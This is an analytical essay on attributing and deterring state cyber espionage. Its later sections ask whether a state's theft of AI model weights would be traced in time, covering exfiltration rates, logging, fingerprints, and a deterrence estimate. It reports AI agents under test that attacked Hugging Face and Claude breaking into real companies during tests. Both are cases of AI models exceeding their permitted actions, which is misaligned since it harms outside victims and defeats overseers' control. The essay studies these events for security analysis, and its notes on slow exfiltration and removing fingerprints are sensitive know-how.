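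The US government raised pressure on China in stages. In May 2014 it charged five officers of APT1's unit, and in April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions against hackers. On 25 September 2015, after press reports that the US was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies, Obama and President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage against governments and armed forces.

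The best-known measurement of what happened next is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, reviewed the activity of 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It identified 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. The table lists the monthly figures from Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* alongside the main events.

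| Date | Event | Intrusions active that month |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | | More than 70 |
| May 2014 | The United States charges five Chinese officers | |
| July 2015 | | 40 |
| September 2015 | Obama and Xi reach their agreement | |
| December 2015 | China reorganises its military cyber forces | |
| May 2016 | | Fewer than 5 |

FireEye's chart shows intrusions that were active in each month, so one that lasted from January to June would presumably count in all six. Dark Reading instead describes these figures as attacks carried out in each month.

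The figures fell by more than 90 per cent from April 2014 to May 2016, but the decline began more than a year before the agreement. In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers took the decline as a sign that China was keeping the agreement. FireEye concluded that the agreement was one step in a longer change, and Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, warned that the figures did not prove the agreement was working.

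The monthly counts are consistent with a larger effect from the agreement, or from the threatened sanctions, than FireEye's conclusion suggests. The number of active intrusions fell by about 30 between April 2014 and July 2015, and by at least another 35 by May 2016. FireEye noticed a drop just before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015, but thought China might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment during the talks.

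The early decline, before the agreement, is better supported than the near-disappearance after it. FireEye published its report in June 2016, when many of that spring's intruders could still have been undetected. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2015, intruders had gone undetected for a median of 146 days. If that also held for Chinese spies in 2016, a count made in June would have missed more than half of the intrusions that began in April. The July 2015 figure is much less affected, because victims had had almost a year to find those intruders.

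The count also covers only groups FireEye could recognise on networks it could see. If an old group changed all its tools and servers, FireEye might not have attributed its new intrusions to any of the 72.

Another comparison exaggerates the change. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) compares 13 groups active after the agreement with the 60 to 70 that researchers tracked in 2013. But the 13 include only groups that FireEye saw breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Other Chinese groups were active in Russia and the Asia-Pacific region in those months.

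### Competing explanations

The charges came at about the right time to explain the start of the decline. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some members of the Obama administration saw the lower numbers as proof that their approach had worked. Nobody expected the five officers to stand trial, but the charges showed that the United States could identify individual officers and was willing to name them publicly.

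Xi was also changing the Chinese armed forces at the time. He had taken charge of a new central body for internet security in February 2014, and his anti-corruption campaign punished officials who used state resources for private ends. The campaign would have given military hackers who stole designs for companies on the side a reason to stop, regardless of US action. The largest reorganisation came on 31 December 2015, when China placed its military cyber forces under a new Strategic Support Force. It cannot have started the decline, which began in 2014, although preparations for it might have contributed. FireEye attributed the decline to a combination of these reforms, public exposure and US pressure, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

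The behaviour of individual groups offers a little more evidence. One group broke into several US organisations until 2014, then appeared to stop, but went on to attack others in Taiwan, India and Japan. It also kept taking over US servers, presumably to use in those attacks. A general loss of staff or money would not explain why it stopped attacking only its American victims, so the change looks more like a response to American pressure. But a second group broke into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016 without changing its tools. Either the pressure never reached that group or its managers thought the risk acceptable.

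A change in who did the hacking could also produce a temporary fall in recorded intrusions. The officers charged in 2014 belonged to the army, while the two men charged in December 2018 over the APT10 intrusions had allegedly worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. If Beijing moved commercial espionage from soldiers to the ministry and its contractors, FireEye may have recorded the army's withdrawal before it could recognise all the replacements.

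### Compliance and the return of activity

It is hard to tell whether China kept the agreement even for a while. CrowdStrike reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into US technology and pharmaceutical companies, beginning the day after the agreement. These attempts do not prove that China breached the agreement, because a breach depends on what the hackers wanted to take and who would have used it.

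FireEye had the same difficulty. It lists ten sets of intrusions into companies between late 2015 and mid-2016, including three groups' attacks on four firms connected with semiconductors. At one US technology company, intruders gathered and compressed files on navigation software, probably to copy them out. Navigation technology has both military and civilian uses, so stealing those files could have been either permitted espionage or forbidden theft to benefit a Chinese competitor. FireEye did not report seeing business documents leave the network after the agreement in any of the ten entries. The intruders may have held back, or investigators may have caught them early or missed the theft.

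The APT10 case is stronger evidence against the view that China had stopped. US prosecutors allege that in about 2014, when FireEye's count was starting to fall, the group began breaking into firms that manage other companies' computers. An intruder who enters through such a firm can reach its customers over connections they trust, and investigators at one customer may never see the original break-in. So while Chinese intrusions were apparently declining, at least one group was using a method that was harder to detect and reached more victims.

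When Britain blamed China for this campaign in December 2018, it said the activity went against commitments China had made in 2015. A month earlier, the NSA official Rob Joyce had said publicly that China was well beyond the bounds of its agreement with the United States. By then, China and the United States were in a trade war, so China had less to gain from keeping the agreement than in 2015.

The 2015 US-China agreement on commercial cyber theft never covered traditional espionage, so later Chinese operations, such as Salt Typhoon's intrusions into telephone companies, do not show that it failed. Nor did it cover the theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The intruder responsible for that theft had entered OPM's network in May 2014, the same month that the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. US pressure may have reduced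 commercial theft while leaving China free to spy on the US government.

The record is consistent with a partial, temporary drop in conspicuous commercial theft and a move to more careful methods during or after that drop. The charges and the threat of sanctions probably contributed, because the changes came soon after them, but Xi's reforms happened too close to the same time to separate the effects.

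### How groups change after exposure

Public reports often include indicators of compromise so that other organisations can look for the same intruder. This forces an exposed group to decide which of its servers and tools it can still use. FireEye describes a Chinese group that had used mostly the same tools since 2009. After a public report described one of its favourite tools in late 2014, the group began to use replacements, some with features to avoid detection. It also kept using some of the exposed tools, perhaps because enough victims had not read the report or acted on it. FireEye saw no coordinated change across the Chinese groups. Each seemed to adapt according to its own resources and how much of its operation had been exposed.

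After its exposure in May 2023, Volt Typhoon adapted only when it lost equipment. In January 2024 the FBI broke up a network of hijacked home and office routers that the group used to hide its traffic, which disrupted its operations more than the exposure had. By August, researchers had found the group exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Versa Director, a program that internet providers use to manage their networks. The group had found this new way in within seven months of losing the routers, and possibly much sooner, since the intrusions began before anyone reported them. Microsoft's Sherrod DeGrippo said that August that the group's operations were continuing unabated, according to SWP.

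Such flaws are scarce, and SWP takes Volt Typhoon's use of one as evidence that the takedown made it harder for the group to break in. SWP also expects a well-resourced group to find replacements, so defenders have to keep looking for it. The group used more resources to get in because its old equipment was gone, but there is no sign that the takedown deterred its government from seeking access.

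Russian military hackers also kept operating after criminal charges. Anatoliy Kovalev of Unit 74455 was among the twelve GRU officers whom US prosecutors charged in July 2018. The Olympic Destroyer indictment of 2020, which charged him again, alleges that the unit carried out further operations until October 2019, 15 months after the first charges. The charges may still have limited where the unit's officers could travel.

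The delays in these cases vary too much to average. APT1 took about three months to resume much of its work and five to operate consistently, while Volt Typhoon may never have paused. Investigators can also time a group's recovery only if they recognise the group again. A group that changed so thoroughly that nobody connected its later intrusions to the old ones would appear to have stopped for good.

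### Whether European penalties work

The EU says its cyber sanctions are meant to deter attacks. According to Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027*, 19 people and seven organisations face asset freezes, and the people also face travel bans. In the SWP working paper *EU Cyber Posture: Why Cyber Deterrence does not work (yet)*, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp (2025) argue that deterrence alone does not change attackers' behaviour and that resilience matters most. EuRepoC (2025) describes the paper as an empirical analysis of how deterrence measures relate to the growth in cyber incidents.

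A growing number of incidents is weak evidence that penalties fail, because the number might have grown faster without them. Suppose a region has 100 incidents in the year before it imposes sanctions and 130 in the year after. The sanctions prevented 30 incidents if there would otherwise have been 160, but none if there would have been 130 anyway. Governments also tend to impose penalties when attacks are getting worse, so penalties and incidents can rise together even if the penalties help.

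EuRepoC builds its dataset from public information, drawing on more than 220 sources and 600 Twitter accounts. If a government starts publishing attributions it would once have kept secret, the number of recorded incidents rises even if the number of intrusions does not. The total also includes incidents caused by criminals and activists, whom a sanction against a Russian officer was unlikely to influence.

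Incident counts can also make sanctions look successful. EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* found that the number of incidents against the EU fell for the first time since the pandemic, while the number of affected targets rose. If the earlier growth in incidents proved that sanctions fail, the 2025 fall would prove that they work, unless the number of targets is the better measure.

Chatham House considers the EU's set of diplomatic responses underused relative to its ambition. If a few late sanctions failed, that would be weak evidence about what quick and heavy ones could achieve.

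A better study would follow particular groups before and after their sponsors were punished, and compare them with similar groups whose sponsors were not. Even that would be difficult, because governments choose whom to punish and may choose the groups that are growing most dangerous. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, acknowledge that it is hard to show that deterrence measures cause particular outcomes. Incident totals cannot establish that resilience is the better investment, though Bendiek and Hemmelskamp may well be right that it is. There is more direct evidence that naming did not stop Volt Typhoon and Unit 74455, since both continued to operate afterward.

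### Reasons to name a state that will not stop

Naming an attacker can be worthwhile even if the attacks continue. SWP argues that speed matters most when the aim is to warn other possible victims, and that investigators can publish an attacker's methods without waiting for a government to blame a state. After an intrusion into the defence company RUAG, the Swiss government identified the attackers as the espionage group Turla and described their methods. Other companies could use that description whether or not Switzerland accused Russia.

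A quick warning can also make stolen material less useful. In 2016, emails stolen from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign circulated widely before the US government had publicly responded to the Russian operation. When several US news organisations received internal documents from Donald Trump's campaign in 2024, they suspected a foreign government and decided not to report the details. SWP says early warnings from Microsoft and US intelligence supported that decision. Such warnings work only when the thief needs someone else to publish the material, so they don't stop a state from using a stolen engineering design itself.

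Repeated accusations may also help to build coalitions. CSIS's *Enter Europe's Cyber Deterrence* judges that the EU's measures do not sufficiently restrain Russia, but argues that collectively identifying Russia's earlier violations helped to bring governments together after the invasion of Ukraine. The invasion was surely the main reason, so the contribution of cyber attributions is uncertain. Accusations have led most clearly to a norm against commercial espionage. Two months after Obama and Xi agreed not to engage in it, the G20 leaders endorsed the same rule, and Britain later cited China's commitments when it condemned APT10.

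Computer Weekly reports that the United States names individual officers partly because investigators can keep tracking a person after a group disbands or changes its name. Being identified may matter more to an officer who hopes to travel or work abroad than to the government that gives him orders.

### Public support for retaliation

A government deciding whether to punish an attacker may also consider what voters will support. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, described invented attacks to 2,025 US respondents, randomly varying details such as the certainty of attribution, and asked them to choose between responses. Less certainty reduced support for retaliation. The effect depended on the suspect and on respondents' politics, and people more readily gave the benefit of the doubt to allies than to rivals. A government may therefore need less proof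 to win public support for punishing China than for punishing France.

*Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) also varied when the attribution arrived. Compared with an overt attack, delayed or less certain attribution made respondents less willing to support retaliation, while the scale of the attack made little difference. This suggests that a long investigation reduces political support for retaliation even if it reaches the right answer. Governments often have to choose between speed and certainty, because waiting for more certainty delays the accusation.

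Kreps and Das (2017), in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that American deaths greatly increased support for retaliatory air strikes. An attribution accepted by both main US parties had a smaller effect, but it raised support for a wider range of responses. Espionage rarely kills anyone directly, so a government that wants to retaliate for it would have to rely more on its attribution being sound and widely accepted.

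People who answer these surveys usually know only what the researchers tell them, and they don't face retaliation or other consequences for choosing a harsh response. Officials may have secret evidence, and they can respond covertly without asking for public support. Their decisions have not always matched public certainty about who was responsible. The United States sanctioned North Korea over the Sony attack while many specialists still had doubts, but never formally accused China of the OPM theft, although most observers blamed China.

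## Whether a theft of AI model weights would be attributed in time

As of December 2026, no government or AI company was known to have confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Google reported in February that it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent actors, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026). Evidence on whether such a theft would be attributed in time therefore still has to come from other intrusions.

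The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. RAND interviewed 32 experts for its study of weight security, and many of those with a national security background said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Companies also keep breaches quiet. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of how its technology was designed. The company told its staff and board that April, but the public learned of the breach only the following year, from *The New York Times*.

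### Routes to the weights and the traces they leave

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to seizing a building by force. It also sorts attackers into five classes by their resources. The lower three are amateurs, professional opportunists, and crime syndicates and company insiders. The fourth covers the standard operations of leading state hackers, which the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 times a year. The fifth covers those countries' top-priority operations, which are rare.

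The experts judged eight of the 38 methods to be feasible for states but probably not for anyone weaker. If investigators found traces of one of these eight, they could largely rule out criminals and concentrate on a few governments. But the experts disagreed most about what the strongest attackers can do, and a state has no reason to use a rare method if a stolen password is enough.

Someone who steals model weights over the network has to copy out a very large file, which RAND puts at terabytes for frontier models. Copying 2 terabytes takes just under two days at 100 megabits per second. A thief who slows to 1 megabit per second to avoid notice needs about six months, though compressing the weights could shorten this, with some loss of quality. RAND's recommendations for stopping state hackers include a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the servers, which would force a thief to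 copy the weights slowly.

The measures that make theft harder also create evidence. RAND advises developers to track every copy of the weights and log every sensitive interaction with them. At higher security levels, it also recommends protecting the logs with hardware so that intruders can't easily erase them. A developer who did all this could probably tell which account had copied the weights and when. But intruders with a stolen login would look like an employee, and investigators would still have to trace them through rented or hijacked machines, as in any other intrusion. If they had entered through a poorly monitored appliance a year earlier, as the BRICKSTORM intruders did, the logs of their entry might be gone.

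An insider leaves different traces, including door records, camera footage and activity on his own accounts. These can identify him quickly without showing whom he worked for. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company thought the device had been there for about two days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). Prosecutors allege that cameras had recorded one of its engineers near the room nearly a dozen times that month. On 5 October, he allegedly left a bag in the office containing his wallet, his identification and a second device. Investigators also reported that a chatbot account tied to his spouse contained prompts about how to build a continuous audio recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, nine days after the discovery.

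US Attorney General Todd Blanche mentioned that the engineer is a Saudi national when he described the case as a serious threat to national security. Nationality alone does not show that a government was involved. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the complaint does not explain what the engineer wanted to do with the recordings, and that OpenAI had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied any weights. The charges are unproven. If he planted the device, investigators identified him in days but had not publicly said whether he was working for anyone.

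To connect an insider to a state, investigators need further evidence, such as payments, messages to a handler or a confession. They have made such a connection before. Between 1987 and 1989, France's foreign intelligence service placed moles in IBM and Texas Instruments to help the French computer maker Bull. The FBI and CIA eventually uncovered the scheme, and the moles lost their jobs, according to Antena 3's *Cel mai mare pericol pentru giganții tech nu sunt hackerii*, a Romanian summary of a CNN report.

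A state could also steal the weights through a supplier, such as a cloud company that hosts them or a firm whose code the developer uses. The supplier would then have the records of the break-in and the developer the records of the copying, and each might need the other's records to understand what had happened. If the supplier has many customers, investigators have more chances to learn of the intrusion, because any customer may notice it first, as FireEye did in the SolarWinds case. Investigators lose that advantage if the attacker tampers only with what the supplier sends to one AI company.

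### Secret use and model fingerprints

A thief who runs the stolen model on his own computers leaves the developer nothing more to observe. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post, Banerjee argues that a state would have good reason to keep such use secret. The state could not easily profit from selling access, since the developer could undercut it, and publishing the weights would reveal that it had stolen them. It might gain much more by secretly using an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research.

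Even if the thief used the weights secretly, a sudden improvement in its own models could attract attention. But honest research or distillation (training one model on another's answers) could also explain the improvement. Unless the victim's government had sources inside the thief's programme, it would probably have to rely on evidence left by the theft itself.

If a thief releases a stolen model, the developer can test whether it is a copy. If he publishes the weights, the developer can compare them with its own. Separately trained models do not end up with the same billions of numbers, so a close match is very strong evidence of copying, and the resemblance can survive a moderate amount of further training. If he only offers access to the model, the developer sees only its answers. For that case, Banerjee suggests a fingerprint, a secret phrase that the developer has trained the model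 to answer in a particular way. The developer can enter the phrase into the suspect service and check whether it gives that answer.

For example, a developer might plant five phrases, each with a reply that an unrelated model would give by chance once in 1,000 tries. If the tests were independent, such a model would get all five right once in a thousand trillion attempts. The phrases would also help distinguish theft from distillation, because someone who trained a new model on the original's ordinary answers would probably never have come across them. A careful thief might remove the fingerprint through further training, so a failed test would not prove that the model was original.

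A successful fingerprint test shows where the model came from, but not who stole it. Banerjee notes that a thief could sell the weights to another state. If a company in a third country bought them and put the model online, the fingerprint would lead to the buyer, who might not know how the seller got the weights.

If every customer and every server held a copy of the model with its own mark, investigators could use the mark to identify which copy had been taken. They would then know where to look for the thief, though they would still need other evidence to connect the thief to a state. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. In one of the cases it cites, the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that a model circulating online was its own, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked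 a watermarked version.

### What two AI companies knew about their intruders

AI companies have identified attackers quickly when the attackers were using their models. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign it calls GTG-1002, in which hackers used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, mostly without success. About two months later, on 13 November, it attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Security researchers criticised the company for publishing no indicators of compromise and little else that would let outsiders check the link to China.

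Two months is faster than most government attributions, but Anthropic had an unusual advantage. The hackers had accounts with the company, so it could study what they had asked Claude to do and when. A group that had stolen Claude's weights could run the same campaign without leaving Anthropic these records.

OpenAI was even faster in July 2026, when it traced an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to its own AI agents. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that agents it had been testing were probably responsible, and it announced this the next day.

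OpenAI had the attacker's computers and records. That August, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A victim of a foreign state's intrusion would have no comparable evidence unless an intelligence service had already penetrated the intruder's network, as Dutch intelligence reportedly had with Cozy Bear.

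Hugging Face's own investigation was harder. According to *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026), its security team asked the leading American AI models to help reconstruct the break-in, but the models' safeguards against hacking blocked the requests. The team instead ran a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. An AI developer would presumably have this problem less often, since it can turn off the safeguards on its own models. OpenAI said it had used its models to work out what the hidden recording device was and where it had come from.

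Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 tests of its models and found three in which Claude had broken into a real company. The first was in April, and Anthropic reported all three on 30 July. Cain writes that two of the three companies did not know about the intrusion until Anthropic told them. Claude had no particular reason to hide, though the companies had weak passwords and may have been less well defended than an AI developer.

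### Public accusations over distillation

The US government's response to distillation gives a rough idea of how it might respond to a weight theft. RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods, although it produces an imitation of the model rather than a copy of the weights. On 8 September 2026, CISA, the NSA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models on a large scale since at least late 2024. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

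The accusation came at least 20 months after the activity began, though officials had suspected DeepSeek much earlier. When the company released its R1 model in January 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks spoke of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security, a website on law and national security. AI companies published more detailed evidence in February 2026, and in July US officials raised the matter privately with Chinese regulators.

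The companies were easier to identify than a thief of model weights would be. They spread their requests over many accounts and used resellers to hide where they came from, but they had to keep sending requests to American services, whereas a thief has to take the weights only once. The companies' models were also public, so the American developers could examine them.

The agencies were less certain about the Chinese government. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that they assessed it was "likely" aware of the activity. That is a weaker claim than saying it ordered the activity, which another government might need to establish before punishing China.

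Penalties were still limited in mid-November, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had written in July that sanctions and export restrictions would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters then reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from research into industry with Beijing's encouragement. Most of those documents were presumably written before the September accusation, so they do not show how companies reacted to it. Distillation is also legal in many circumstances. China might expect a much harsher response if its intelligence services broke into a company and stole its model weights.

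### How quickly stolen weights lose value

A stolen model is most useful while it is better than anything the thief could get legally. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best models overall by about four months. The thief loses the advantage once an open model catches up with the stolen one. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, which suggests that a stolen model would benefit China for somewhat longer if its developers can't close the gap by other means.

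The table compares these periods with how long governments took to attribute other intrusions. All three columns are based on the guess that the thief copies the weights on the day he gets in. If he needs three months to reach the weights, investigators have up to three months longer to catch him before he can use them.

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| From copying to detection | 0 days (guess: the transfer sets off an alarm) | 4 months (Mandiant's median for espionage and North Korean IT workers) | 13 months (average in the BRICKSTORM cases) |
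| From detection to formal attribution | 22 days (US Treasury, 2024) | 8 months (middle of the 6-to-10-month estimate) | 30 months (Equifax) |
| Total | 22 days | 12 months | 43 months |

In the middle column, open models overtake the stolen one eight months before any government names the thief. If the theft went unnoticed for four months, investigators would have about 76 days to support an accusation against China within six and a half months of the theft. Governments have attributed a few intrusions that fast, including the attack on Viasat and the intrusion at the US Treasury, but most well-known espionage cases took longer.

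Governments could attribute a theft privately sooner than they could publicly. US agencies had provisionally attributed SolarWinds, and reportedly WannaCry, within about a month. A government willing to act secretly on such a judgement could respond while the stolen model was still ahead of other models, provided someone had noticed the theft.

The four-month figure is only a rough proxy for how long a thief would benefit. It compares models on tests of ability, but a model that others have overtaken can still write malware or analyse intercepted messages as well as before. It also counts from public release, so a thief who took a model its developer was still using only internally could have a longer lead.

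Some gains also last after the model is out of date. Banerjee imagines a future model that makes AI research five times as fast. With enough computing power, a state that used it for four months would complete research that would otherwise have taken 20 months, a gain of 16 months. Naming the thief after a year would not reverse that. Such a model would be far more valuable to steal than one that only answers customers' questions a little better than its open competitors.

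The gap between open and closed models may depend partly on copying. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which evaluators placed third on a leading capability index, behind two American systems, according to Cain. US agencies accuse Moonshot and other companies of distillation. If American developers learned to prevent distillation, Chinese models might fall further behind, and stolen weights would then keep their value longer.

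### A rough estimate of the deterrent

To deter a theft, the expected penalty must exceed the thief's gain. The table gives low, middle and high values for each step of this condition, with the guesses marked.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim detects the theft within a year | 30% (half of the middle value: guess) | 60% (from the BRICKSTORM average) | 87% (from Mandiant's median) |
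| Government attributes it within a year of detection | 33% (guess) | 67% (four of six known cases) | 90% (guess) |
| Government punishes the state | 20% (guess) | 50% (three of six known cases) | 90% (guess) |
| All three happen | 2% | 20% | 70% |
| Penalty needed to deter, as a multiple of the thief's gain | 50 | 5 | 1.4 |

The middle and high values for detection rest on another guess, that an undetected intruder has the same chance of being found each day. With Mandiant's median of 122 days, victims would find half of the remaining intruders every 122 days, and so 87 per cent within a year. With the BRICKSTORM average of 393 days, they would find about 60 per cent within a year. Both figures omit intrusions that are never found, and the low value assumes that these make up half of all intrusions.

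RAND is more pessimistic about detection, writing that most advanced persistent threats last for years before anyone discovers them. However, the study it cites measures how long software flaws stay secret, which doesn't show how long intrusions last, because an attacker can use one secret flaw for years in many short intrusions. In *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Shows How Easily America's AI Secrets Could Slip Out*, Nelson relays better evidence of weak defences from the news site Vox. Friendly hackers reportedly got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts within 72 hours, and a start-up got into Anthropic's internal Slack, a messaging service, in under 12 hours. Neither result shows that the hackers could have reached the weights, or how soon the companies would have noticed a hostile intruder.

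The middle value for attribution is based on the six well-known espionage cases for which we know either the discovery date or the latest it could have been. Governments formally named the state within a year in four of them (SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange, Storm-0558 and Salt Typhoon). This count treats the review board's report on Storm-0558 as a formal attribution and assumes that nobody discovered Salt Typhoon long before the press reported it. The high value allows for agencies that reach a conclusion privately and act on it.

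The middle estimate for punishment, 50 per cent, is based on the six cases that ended in a formal attribution. In three of them (Equifax, SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon), the United States announced charges or sanctions over the intrusion at the same time as the attribution or within a few months of it. Any secret penalties would raise the figure. But charging four officers who will never stand trial, as in the Equifax case, probably does their government very little harm, so penalties large enough to matter may be much rarer.

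Suppose a state values the stolen weights at $200 million, a guess roughly equal to what Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra. The penalty would have to cost the state about $280 million with the high values, $1 billion with the middle values and $10 billion with the low ones. Travel bans on a few officers would cost it far less than $280 million, while trade restrictions could cost it $10 billion.

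Delay makes less difference than the probabilities. In the middle column, if the state discounts future penalties by a sixth for each year, a punishment that arrives after two years has to be about seven times the gain instead of five. Raising the chance of detection from 60 to 87 per cent would lower the multiple from 5 to about 3.4, and raising the chance of punishment from 50 to 90 per cent would lower it to about 2.8. An AI developer can work to improve detection on its own, but only governments can make punishment more likely.

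### Whether the size of the prize helps the victim

The high values may be realistic if the theft of a leading model prompts an exceptional investigation. The FBI arrested a suspect nine days after OpenAI found a microphone, and it would presumably assign far more people to a case of stolen weights. Investigators would also start with a short list of suspects, because few states can run a frontier model at scale. Banerjee doubts that even Russia has the hardware to compete with OpenAI commercially. Intelligence agencies could watch the likeliest thieves in advance and so complete some of the attribution work before the theft.

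The United States could also impose a heavy penalty by cutting off the American chips that China's AI developers depend on. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. Losing the chips would hurt the same industry that stood to gain from the stolen weights, and it would limit how widely China could use those weights. This could easily cost China more than the $1 billion in the example above.

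But an exceptional investigation can begin only after somebody notices the theft, and the thief will have planned to avoid notice. A short list of suspects can also be a weakness. If everyone expects China to be responsible, another state that wants the weights could let suspicion fall on Beijing. The threat to withhold chips is also a weaker deterrent now, because the United States already restricts them for other reasons and China expects to lose access anyway. The Straits Times reported that the United States said on 16 November 2026 that it would tighten the limits further.

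A state might, however, want the weights enough to accept almost any likely penalty. Sacks said of the American lead over China that "every month counts". If leaders in Beijing agree, they may consider a few months' progress worth years of sanctions, particularly since nobody can make them give the knowledge back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Vox, "If China wants to get the stuff, China will get the stuff." He was talking about weak security at AI companies, but a state that expects to succeed easily also has more reason to try. The US government never formally attributed the OPM theft, so China would not have learned from that case to expect a severe response to every important loss.

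Banerjee, however, doubts that the weights of an ordinary released model are worth so much. If open models are only a few months behind, a thief gains little over what he could soon download, and weights alone reveal little about how they were produced. A discovered theft would also lead AI companies to tighten security, so a state may get only one good opportunity and prefer to save it.

The two arguments are therefore strongest for different models. A state that steals a model already on sale gains a lead of perhaps four to six months, and a credible threat to its chip supply could outweigh that gain even if the chance of punishment were only 20 per cent. Stealing an unreleased model that greatly accelerated research could bring a gain many times larger. If a government valued such a model at $20 billion, the penalty under the middle estimate would have to be $100 billion, and the government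 imposing it would have to be very sure that it was punishing the right state.
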